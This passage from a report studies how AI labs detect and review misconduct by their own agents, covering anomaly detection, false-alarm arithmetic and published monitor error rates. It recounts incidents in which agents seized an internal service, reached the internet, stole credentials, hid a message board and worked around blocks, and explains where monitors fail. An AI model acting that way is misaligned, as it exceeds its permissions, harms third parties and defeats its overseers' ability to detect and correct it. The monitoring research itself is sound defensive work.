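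This assumption may be hard to satisfy at a busy lab. The experiments used prompts and answers of at most 512 tokens and processed one request at a time. Commercial servers process many requests together, which Rinberg and colleagues identify as the most common source of rounding differences. Agents' prompts also tend to be much longer and to vary from job to job. The test could still work under these conditions, but a lab would need to measure its own error rates first.

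### Leaks and calls that these checks miss

Bandwidth limits and inference verification are designed for a compromised server and apply to the traffic leaving it. An attacker who copies the weights from a backup or through a developer's machine avoids both unless the lab limits those routes too. Rinberg and colleagues say that their method is not enough on its own and that a lab also needs other protections, including encrypted backups, restricted developer access and limits on how much any one customer can query the model. Query limits address a different kind of theft, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the original's answers.

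Verification also fails if a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. The trusted copy would give the same answer as the server, so the replay would find no mismatch. A bandwidth limit would still slow the leak.

Neither bandwidth limits nor verification helps detect a short call to an outside model. Such a call is far too small to approach a bandwidth limit, and it may not count towards the limit because it leaves from the agent's sandbox and not from the inference server. Verification would also pass a command that sends the agent's work to another company's model, because the lab's own model produced the command and a replay with the same seed would reproduce it. The verification log would contain the command, but a person or a monitor would have to read it and recognise that nobody had approved the call.

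## Looking for unusual behaviour by an agent

A call to an outside model may contain nothing confidential and go to a permitted address, but still be unusual for the job that made it. Behavioural anomaly detection compares an account's or workload's activity with its usual pattern and flags deviations. Security teams developed it to catch employees who misuse their legitimate access.

### Baselines and scores

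The detector starts with logs. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) summarises each employee's day by after-hours activity, files opened and copied, suspicious web requests, and emails sent outside the company. Other systems also use login times, and how much data was sent and where. The software uses these records to calculate a baseline of the account's normal activity, and often another for the employee's peers, such as people in the same role.

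Suppose an account sends the following amounts of data out of the network on ten working days, in megabytes:

42, 56, 48, 51, 46, 58, 44, 54, 48, 53.

The mean is 50 MB. The standard deviation, which measures how much the days vary around the mean, is 5 MB. If the account sends 80 MB the next day, that day's score is

(80 − 50) ÷ 5 = 6.

With an alarm threshold of 3, the software would flag any day above 65 MB. But if the employee's peers average 75 MB with a standard deviation of 10 MB, the same day scores only 0.5 when measured against the peer average. The employee may have started a task that colleagues do regularly.

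The software then combines its evidence. A simple system might give two points for the unusual volume, two for a first connection to a website and one for a login at 3 a.m., and alert an analyst at five points. Kausar and colleagues require several kinds of evidence before their system confirms an attack. In ten runs of their own simulation, each with eight malicious insiders, this requirement reduced confirmed false alarms from at least 33.7 per run to 0.2 or fewer. However, the system took longer to confirm real attacks.

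On this account's baseline, sending a one-terabyte weight file would score about 200,000. A 20 KB request to an outside model would add 0.004 to the day's score, and a hundred such requests would add 0.4.

### Google's detector

Google has used a detector called Facade since 2018. It scores individual accesses to documents, database tables and internal web services (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024).

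For each access, one neural network converts facts about the employee into a list of numbers. These facts include job type, length of employment, and the people the employee meets, reviews code with or shares a manager with. A second network does the same for the document, using the people who have opened it. Training moves the two lists close together for normal accesses, and the anomaly score is the distance between them.

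Google has too few real attacks to train on, so Facade treats past accesses as normal and creates artificial anomalies by pairing one employee's access with another employee's details. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this ranks accesses by a ratio called lift:

lift = P(access, given the employee's context) ÷ P(access).

Suppose a document accounts for one in 10,000 accesses across the company but one in 100 among people who work with its owners. For those people the lift is 100, so the access looks normal. For people in a distant department, where the rate is one in a million, the lift is 0.01 and the access looks suspicious. A document therefore does not cause alarms merely because few people open it.

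Facade also ignores an unusual access if several people with similar colleagues made a similar one at about the same time, because they probably shared a business reason. It then groups each person's accesses over a week by similarity and adds together the highest score from each group. If three nearly identical accesses score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and an unrelated one scores 0.7, the total is 1.6 instead of 3.2. This prevents a web page that triggers hundreds of background requests from making someone look suspicious.

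To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, including unpublished AI research and model weights. They did not take any data out of the company. If analysts had audited the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have found three or four of the 15, assuming they recognised the attacks. That is a low detection rate, but ten audits a day is very little work for a company with more than 100,000 employees. Analysts could have found the highest-ranked single access by one of the 15 by auditing fewer than three in every million accesses.

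Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses files that belong to their normal work. This is a serious gap for detecting external model calls, because they mostly use files the agent was told to work on.

### The CERT dataset

Few companies can share records like Google's, so researchers often use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which contains synthetic records about imaginary employees. The dataset covers email, file access, web traffic, logins and devices such as USB drives, according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026). Malicious users are rare. One widely used version, r4.2, has 70 among 1,000 employees, and another, r6.2, has five among 4,000.

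Kausar and colleagues tested their method on 501 days of records for 252 users from r4.2. The method identified malicious users better than several standard anomaly detectors and reduced false alarms. Kantchelian and colleagues note that studies using CERT often report false-positive rates of around 1%, which would be far too high for Google.

Real networks would probably produce more false alarms than that. The CERT software generated normal activity by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are much more varied and unpredictable. The dataset also lacks chat threads, project tickets and descriptions of code changes, which make up much of the record at a modern company. *Chimera* (2025), a project that simulates insiders with language models, adds that companies often update their systems, which changes what normal logs look like.

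Kausar and colleagues found a similar problem with email. Their classifier, trained on Enron emails, did not work on synthetic emails about running facilities, but it reached an F1 score of 0.974 after further training on that kind of email. A lab should therefore expect to train and test a detector on its own records, however well the detector scored elsewhere.

### What changes when the account belongs to an agent

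Several of the usual signals are uninformative for agents. Activity at 3 a.m. isn't suspicious, because an agent keeps working when somebody leaves a job running. One job may involve a few small files and the next may download a large dataset, so a baseline for data volume that covers both is so wide that almost nothing looks unusual.

Agents can also act faster than analysts can respond. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. The survey came from Trellix, a security vendor, so the figure is only a rough guide. For comparison, OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that agents working at scale could overwhelm insider-threat methods that depend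 on human labour.

Facade's rule about shared behaviour could also backfire. It depends on several people being much harder to compromise than one. But a thousand copies of a model may all have the same fault, so unusual behaviour that many of them share is not necessarily harmless. Agents could also split up an unwanted task so that no single run looks strange. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), a plan for overseeing agents at Google DeepMind, notes that most existing detection systems are not suited to behaviour spread out this way.

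The baseline shifts with every new model, and sometimes during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the July break-in and found that the agents in that run had probed infrastructure outside their tasks more often as training went on. A detector that continually updated its baseline might have stopped flagging this probing.

Kantchelian and colleagues measured a related effect by adding their simulated attacks to Facade's training data as if they were normal. Facade could still find some attacks when the data contained 16 copies of each, but did worse than chance with 256. A lab can reduce this risk by comparing each new model's behaviour with behaviour from a fixed period that the lab has checked for misconduct, as well as with the model's recent behaviour.

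Kantchelian et al. acknowledge that Facade does not apply to AI agents, because it describes people mainly by who they work with. They consider it an open question how to describe an account with no meetings or manager. A model's version, instructions, tools and assigned task seem like reasonable substitutes, but a lab would have to test them.

### An identity for every run

A baseline is useful only if the detector knows whose activity it is measuring. Suppose 1,000 agents share one credential, and each behaves like the account in the earlier example. Their combined daily mean is 50,000 MB. If their volumes vary independently, the combined standard deviation is

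5 × √1,000 ≈ 158 MB.

When one agent sends an extra 30 MB, its own score would be 6, but the score for the shared credential is

30 ÷ 158 ≈ 0.19.

The other agents' normal variation hides the unusual activity. Even if the detector raised an alarm, nobody could tell from the credential which agent had caused it.

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the internal package service until early July, when the company stopped giving it to new workloads. The change did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face a few days later. Separate identities mainly help people notice and trace misconduct, and people still need other controls to stop it.

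Companies usually give an agent access in one of two ways. The first is to let it use an employee's permissions. Auth0's *AI agents are not users* points out that the agent can then do anything the employee can, whatever its task. The logs may also attribute its actions to the employee. The second is to give it a service account, an account for software, which often has broad and permanent access. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) warns that text in a prompt can influence what an agent does with such an account. Both companies sell identity software, but their criticism fits what happened at OpenAI.

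Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. For a lab, an identity for each run would be more useful than one for each model, because thousands of runs may use the same model for different jobs.

The lab could issue a temporary credential when a run starts and record the model version, the task and the person who launched it. A helper agent would get its own credential, linked to the run that started it. The proxy and model gateway could then attach the run's identity to every log entry. The credential should work only from that run's sandbox, since OpenAI's agents passed credentials to one another in July.

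OpenAI is extending its monitoring of identities and network activity across its research environments. It is also adding sensors to host machines to detect unusual workloads, and building tools that can stop evaluations for a specific workload, agent or task. Those tools will depend on accurate records of which run belongs to which task.

### Logs, task definitions and replay

Agents are also easier to monitor than human staff in some ways. A lab can keep complete records of what its own models do, while an employer has nothing comparable for its staff. After the July incident, OpenAI used such records to review millions of past runs for behaviour it had not known to look for when they took place.

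An agent's task can also be much narrower than an employee's job. If a run is supposed to repair one testing system, the lab can compare it with other repairs of that system instead of with everything the agent's account has done. A type of call to an outside model that is common across the lab may never happen in those repairs.

A lab can also build a baseline by running the same task repeatedly. Suppose that 200 replays produce no calls to an outside model. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing none would be

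0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the lab can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%. Phuong and colleagues add that a lab can clear an agent's memory, reproduce an incident and change one condition at a time. It makes little sense to test a single employee so intensively, but tests of one model provide evidence about all its copies.

Replays are informative only if they resemble the real job. In an evaluation after the July incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A baseline from one setup could be badly wrong for another. Replays also have to run long enough, since the PostTrainBench agent broke its rule only after hours of failed attempts.

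Task difficulty also seems to be a useful warning sign. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the break-in, but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unapproved message board. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to use the board. A lab could watch long, unsuccessful runs more closely, even before the agent does anything unusual on the network.

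### Tests on agents' tool calls

Researchers have started to test detectors on agents' tool calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained software to recognise sessions in which an attacker had tampered with what an agent sent to its tools or received from them. The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, across 80 tasks such as managing calendars and files.

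Some versions of the detector use only metadata (the tool's name, the length of its reply and a number computed from the request). Others use the text of the requests and replies. Zavrak measured them by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector read | Tasks also seen in training | New tasks |
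|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text | 0.992 | 0.891 |

These figures are for one type of neural network. The metadata detector had largely learned to recognise the tasks, so it scored well when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. A lab constantly gives agents new tasks, so the right-hand column is more relevant.

The best detector on new tasks used decision trees on the text and reached an AUROC of 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones. On a second dataset of shorter and more varied sessions, the highest AUROC was only 0.784. That detector caught 61.3% of attacked sessions and flagged 21.1% of normal ones.

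Attacks that changed only the agent's request to a tool were the hardest to find. In one test, a neural network caught 36.8% of them, compared with 86.9% of attacks that changed both the request and the tool's reply. An unsanctioned model call through a permitted tool might be similarly hard to find, because the request could be the only unusual part.

These tests differ from a lab's situation. An outsider caused the misbehaviour, attacked sessions outnumbered normal ones by about six to one, and the detector judged each session only after it had ended. The detector also learned from labelled attacks, and labs have few of those. A comparable detector had an AUROC of 0.584 when 1% of the sessions were labelled and 0.800 when 10% were.

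Other detectors use different evidence. *TraceAegis* (2025) examines the order, inputs and outputs of tool calls, which a gateway can record without access to the agent's reasoning. Zavrak reports that TraceAegis achieved an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. Another system in Zavrak's review, which used records of software activity, flagged 66.7% of harmless data. A third, MindGuard, detected tampered tools with an average precision of 94–99% by reading the agent's internal calculations. A lab can see these calculations for its own models, but an ordinary customer can't.

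General-purpose language models may miss many abnormal runs. In *TrajAD* (2026), a small Qwen model found 69% of them and a small Phi model found 28%, because both tended to treat an agent's actions as valid by default. A model trained specifically for this task did much better, and current frontier models might also improve on the two small ones. The runs covered work such as mathematics, coding and web browsing, so these results concern mistakes in general more than security breaches.

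### Whether agents are insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI models as insiders in sensitive settings. Under the US government definitions it cites, an insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that causes harm, whether deliberately or not. An agent can meet both conditions. But most existing policies refer to a "person" or "personnel", so monitoring programmes may leave agents out.

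Google DeepMind (2026) takes this approach to agents that it does not fully trust. Phuong and colleagues explain that agents, like employees, need extensive access to do their work, so a company cannot rely on blocking alone and must also detect and respond to misuse. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy "precise" and compares a misaligned agent to an employee who sincerely follows a subtly wrong version of the company's goals. It adds that no test before deployment can reveal such an agent. But that claim follows from defining the agent as one that behaves correctly under testing, and does not show that such agents are common.

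The comparison with human insiders is weaker on motive. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checked a fictional company's safety plan against British guidance on human insiders. It noted that the plan's scenarios of deliberate scheming may not occur if agents have no motivation. The comparison was still useful because it showed that the plan had overlooked cases in which an agent influences employees or helps a malicious outsider.

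Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that AI is "systematically different from humans" (*Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself*, 2026). One difference is that agents do not fear dismissal or prosecution, which companies partly rely on to stop employees from taking data. Another is the proportion that could be insider threats. Phuong and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.1% of employees are, but in the worst case nearly all of a company's agents could be. Anomaly detection would fail in that case, however good its scoring was, because it assumes that most behaviour is acceptable.

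The insider comparison therefore seems more useful for deciding what agents may access and what to log than for deciding what counts as suspicious. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that Google DeepMind analysed one million coding tasks and found that most flagged problems came from overzealous agents, not malicious intent. An agent that calls an outside model because it is stuck would fit that pattern, and a detector that looks for signs of a grievance or a plan would probably miss it.

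## False alarms and the work of reviewing them

People have to review what a detector flags, and a lab has far more agent sessions than reviewers. How much of their work is wasted on false alarms depends partly on the quality of the detector, but more on how rare real misconduct is.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose that a lab's agents run a million sessions a day, and 10 of them include an unsanctioned model call. A detector catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises

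10 × 0.9 = 9

true alerts and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

false ones. Its precision is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any combination of rates:

P(bad | alert) = P(bad) × P(alert | bad) ÷ [P(bad) × P(alert | bad) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)].

Here P(alert | bad) is the detection rate and P(alert | harmless) is the false-positive rate. P(bad) is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad. People tend to forget the base rate when they judge results intuitively, so they expect nearly every alert from a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate to be correct. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to computer security.

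A better detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all 10 bad sessions, its precision would still be only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only nine false alerts a day, which requires a false-positive rate of

9 ÷ 999,990 ≈ 0.000009,

or 9 in a million. That is about 110 times lower than the rate in the example.

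Axelsson reached a similar figure for a much smaller network of a few dozen workstations, which produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. In the tests that Axelsson reviewed, anomaly detectors had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high, while some detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to an acceptable rate. The products tested are long obsolete, but the same calculation applies to current detectors.

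A published false-positive rate also has to refer to the right unit. A rate of 0.4% per action sounds low, but if an agent takes 100 actions in a session and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

### Reviewer hours

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 1,009 daily alerts, review takes 168 hours a day. The lab would need 21 people on eight-hour shifts every day, including weekends, to find nine bad sessions. With nine true and nine false alerts, review would take three hours a day.

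Reviewing an alert will probably take more than ten minutes. The reviewer has to find out what the agent did, in a session that may have lasted all night, and whether anyone had approved it. An alert about a call to an outside model could take an afternoon to resolve if the person who launched the job is away. An up-to-date record of which models each job may call would save much of this time.

Anthropic described its own review process in an April 2026 risk update. Its main system is an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the agents have acted. One part reads both the agents' prompts and their replies, and flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it covered. A second stage discarded 95% of these flags. Software then summarised the rest and sent a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Across the whole system, people reviewed about 50 trajectories a week.

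If the same percentages applied to a million sessions a day, the monitor would flag 10,000 and the second stage would leave 500, or 3,500 a week. Fifty reviews would cover about 1.4% of those. Anthropic has not published its traffic volume, so the real share may be quite different. But 50 half-hour reviews a week take only 25 hours, less than one full-time job, so the number probably reflects how many reviewers were available as well as how many flags deserved review.

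### Published error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detailed figures for a monitor of real agents. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether the coding agent may take an action that could do damage, such as running a shell command or fetching a web page. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reconsiders the action, this time reasoning through the case.

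Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The table compares the results with those for the offline monitors in the April update. The tests differed, so only the two auto mode rows are directly comparable.

| Monitor | Ordinary traffic flagged | Real dangerous cases missed | Synthetic cases missed |
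|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Offline monitor, agent's output only | 1.2% | Not given | 28% |
| Offline monitor, prompts and output | 1.0% | 2 of 7 | 0% |

Adding the second stage of auto mode removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the number of real dangerous actions let through. With both stages, auto mode missed about nine of 52 such actions, or 17%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

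In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Monitors for outside model calls would probably make similar mistakes, because approvals are often vague.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, to attack the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate on ordinary traffic may differ. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Some of those blocks were presumably correct,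 but sending them all to a security team would have produced about 100,000 alerts per million sessions.

The results for the offline monitors also warrant caution. A METR researcher spent three weeks looking for ways to evade them, and the best human-designed strategy worked almost every time. Anthropic believes its models would be unlikely to find and reliably use such weaknesses on their own. The second stage had only one simple test. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the system surfaced four. With five cases, the true detection rate could be anything from about 28% to 99%.

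*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that outsiders cannot judge these systems from what the companies have published. It objects that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. The April update does include the test on five transcripts, but that test is too small to answer the objection. GovAI also gives little weight to the agreement between OpenAI's monitor and employees' reports, because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

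Some traffic never reaches a monitor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitor that reads prompts and output checked 25% of the more consequential tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. Long coding jobs gave the monitor many chances to sample, so it read about half of those agents' text at some point. But it was unlikely to read any single exchange in the 0.2% group, however good it was at spotting misconduct. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This should catch more misconduct, but it will also produce more flags.

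### Why honest work looks suspicious

An agent that cannot download a package may try several other sources, look up their addresses and read configuration files to find out what is wrong. An agent searching for a way out of its sandbox might do the same things in the same order. Auto mode blocks agents that hit a login error and start searching for other access keys, although most of them are probably trying to finish the job. Anthropic notes that this kind of overreach is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

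Security evaluations are even harder to monitor because they ask a model to break into something, so a detector for break-ins should go off constantly. They also reward persistence and creative probing, and labs run them thousands of times. In these evaluations, Anthropic uses neither auto mode nor the classifiers that block customers from hacking, because both flag too much. In September 2026, it tested how both would have responded to the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

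The hacking classifiers would have stopped all three. They flagged the opening instructions, which described an offensive security exercise, and would have done the same in an evaluation where nothing went wrong. When Anthropic gave them only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. The classifiers detect hacking well, but their flags give a reviewer very little help in identifying which evaluation has gone out of bounds.

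Auto mode would have blocked 66% of one model's actions and 55% of another's, but only 7% of the third's. Anthropic suspects that the third model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, where auto mode has instructions not to block intended activity. A lab that adds an exception like this to avoid false alarms may exempt the sessions most likely to go wrong.

An agent's own explanation can also mislead a monitor. In one of the three incidents, the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. The offline monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. This risk is part of why auto mode's classifier never reads the agent's reasoning. But removing the reasoning from every monitor's input would be a mistake. In another of the incidents, the monitor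 flagged the run only because the model had identified the harm in writing.

Better-designed evaluations would reduce false alarms. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often start looking outside its limits. The evaluators must also give the monitor a list of allowed targets and actions. The monitor can then check whether an attack is on the list, which is easier than deciding whether an attack is taking place.

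### When reviewers get it wrong

Reviewers can also make a good detector useless by dismissing its correct alerts. This happened at Anthropic with training environments, the tasks on which a model is trained and scored. Some had flaws that let a model score well by cheating, and automated monitors flagged these for human review. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and staff could not filter or fix the flawed ones fast enough.

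In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, it found cases in which reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Training on flawed environments can have serious consequences. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model became willing to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack other systems.

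Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers dismissed those flags. A backlog and an expectation that most flags are false would be enough to cause the dismissals. In 2000, Axelsson suspected that an operator would learn to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. Computer security had no experiments on this at the time, so Axelsson relied on studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

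Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, which asked them to approve its commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

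Anthropic used this result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less about damage. Neither point easily explains the decline during a session, which Axelsson would have predicted. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests a security team may do better with a few well-explained cases than with a long list of individual actions.

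Wrong dismissals also distort a lab's statistics. If the lab calculates its false-positive rate from reviewers' verdicts, every real incident they dismiss counts as a false alarm. The detector then looks worse than it is, and engineers may make it less sensitive. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A lab could also recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts or plant synthetic attacks in the review queue. GovAI recommends that companies publish how many synthetic attacks reviewers escalate and how long detection takes.

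### Reducing the load

Narrow rules help most, because they change the base rate. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million daily sessions try to reach a destination outside their approved list, and that these include 8 of the 10 bad ones. If the lab applies the same detector only to this group, it gets

8 × 0.9 = 7.2

true alerts and about 10 false ones, for a precision of 42%. The detector is no better than before, but reviewers now spend less than three hours a day instead of 168. The lab pays for this by missing the two bad sessions that used an approved destination, as the PostTrainBench agent did. It also has to maintain the approved lists, and researchers have to put up with them.

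A lab that cannot narrow its rules can rank its alerts and review only the highest-ranked ones. This fixes the workload in advance, as in Google's test of ten audits a day, but reviewers never see the alerts below the cut-off. Anthropic reported two incidents in which its model Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage of monitoring flagged both, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the second stage prioritized more catastrophic risks. An alert about an agent asking an outside model for help with a bug might rank low for the same reason.

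A lab could also require two kinds of evidence before raising an alert. Suppose a weak second detector catches half of the bad sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, requiring both to agree leaves 4.5 true alerts and 10 false ones a day. Precision rises from 0.9% to 31%, but the lab misses more than half of the bad sessions. If both detectors react to the same unusual download, the gain in precision may disappear.

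A detector can also accumulate evidence over time, as the sequential test for model outputs does. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. Waiting works better against a long campaign than against a single request, because the lab's code may already be on another company's servers by the time a second signal arrives.

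Using a language model as the first reviewer saves the most labour. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and simple checks flagged 9.2 million of them. At five minutes each, these would have taken people about 767,000 hours, or more than 380 working years. Claude reviewed them instead, and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about but no others of similar severity. Finding the four known cases is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how many unknown ones the search might have missed. An earlier search had overlooked a whole set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

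A model reviewer also makes mistakes, as the rise in auto mode's miss rate from 6.6% to 17% shows. It may share blind spots with the agent if both come from the same family of models. Anthropic looked for signs that its models were covering for each other and found none, but its tests were small and mostly graded by another Claude model. A lab could estimate what the reviewer misses by having people read a random sample of the cases it cleared, though this would take time.

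Automatic pauses guard against people responding too late or not at all. In June 2026, for example, an alert did not stop an evaluation. Anthropic's newer classifier for its internal security evaluations blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping tasks automatically is practical only if false alarms are very rare. At auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a run of 1,000 actions would have about a 2% chance of finishing without a false alarm.

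Auto mode therefore blocks the individual action and lets the agent try something else. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, and the system involves a person only after repeated blocks. The disadvantage is that a determined agent gets more attempts. When Anthropic replayed one of the incidents with auto mode on, the model often tried to work around the blocks, though only in simple ways, and the classifier usually blocked it again.

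Pausing whole categories of work is safer but creates another queue for reviewers. When Anthropic restarted most of its training after the summer's pause, some environments had to stay off until someone could review them by hand.

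## What was caught and missed in incidents of 2025 and 2026

The public incidents give some idea of how these tools and their reviewers perform outside tests. In one case at OpenAI, a tool raised an alert roughly a day after agents took over an internal service, but people took another eight days to recognise the takeover. In several cases at Anthropic, there was no alert, and the company found out what its models had done by rereading transcripts months later.

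### OpenAI's alerts from May to July

OpenAI's case is the easiest to reconstruct, because its technical report gives the time of many events to the minute. The earliest trace OpenAI has found is a file that an agent wrote to the internal package service on 20 April 2026. OpenAI intended agents to fetch software from that service, so storing files there was already unusual, but the company mentions no alert. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet, six weeks before 8 July, when OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in begins.

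OpenAI had at least five signals before it connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July.

| Date | Signal | What people did | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw disallowed internet access and agents leaving each other messages | No response reported | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep | Investigated, but let the evaluation continue | 23 |
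| 5 July | Monitoring flagged trouble with the package service after an outage | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on 7 July | 15 |
| 9 July | Outbound controls refused a connection to the internet | No response reported | 11 |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Stopped the evaluations | 1 |

The May observation was the earliest of these and probably the most informative. Staff saw that agents were accessing the internet without permission and communicating with each other. The news does not seem to have spread widely. About 40 days later, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know that the agents had a message board.

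By then, on-call responders had also come across the message board. The alert on 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports in turn to see which respond. Agents had taken administrator control of the package service the evening before, so the alert came within about a day. The responders traced the sweep to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The responders advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a port sweep looks fairly normal in an evaluation that asks agents to break into systems.

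The agents kept control of the service for another eight days, until their own activity overloaded it. It became unavailable late on 4 July, and the engineers restoring it found an unauthorised administrator account. The outage thus led OpenAI to recognise the takeover about nine days after it happened. Responders shut the service down that day and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next.

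The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and an agent reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. OpenAI had fixed the flaw that the agents had used, but then had agents do the same kinds of task with the same service.

On 6 July, three requests for outside addresses through the rebuilt service returned errors, and on 9 July the outbound controls refused a direct connection. OpenAI mentions no alert from these failures, or any other alert between 5 July and 19 July, a period that includes the whole break-in. The 731 MB file that agents took on 12 July came into the research environment through the package service. That service presumably handles large downloads routinely, so the file's size would not have stood out.

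The alert that finally prompted a response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. That was faster than the 15-hour average in the Trellix survey of security chiefs, but in those hours agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

According to OpenAI, the activity behind this alert was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in while investigating a separate problem. If the agents had stopped their activity after 13 July, it might not have discovered that role without outside help. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in someone's account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation,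 Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package service.

This happened on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had regained internet access and nine days after confidential data was first taken from Hugging Face's servers. On 17 July, OpenAI had read about the break-in and asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A shared list of the addresses and accounts involved might have shortened the three-day gap between that contact and 20 July.

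Containment took even longer. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using that family of research models. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

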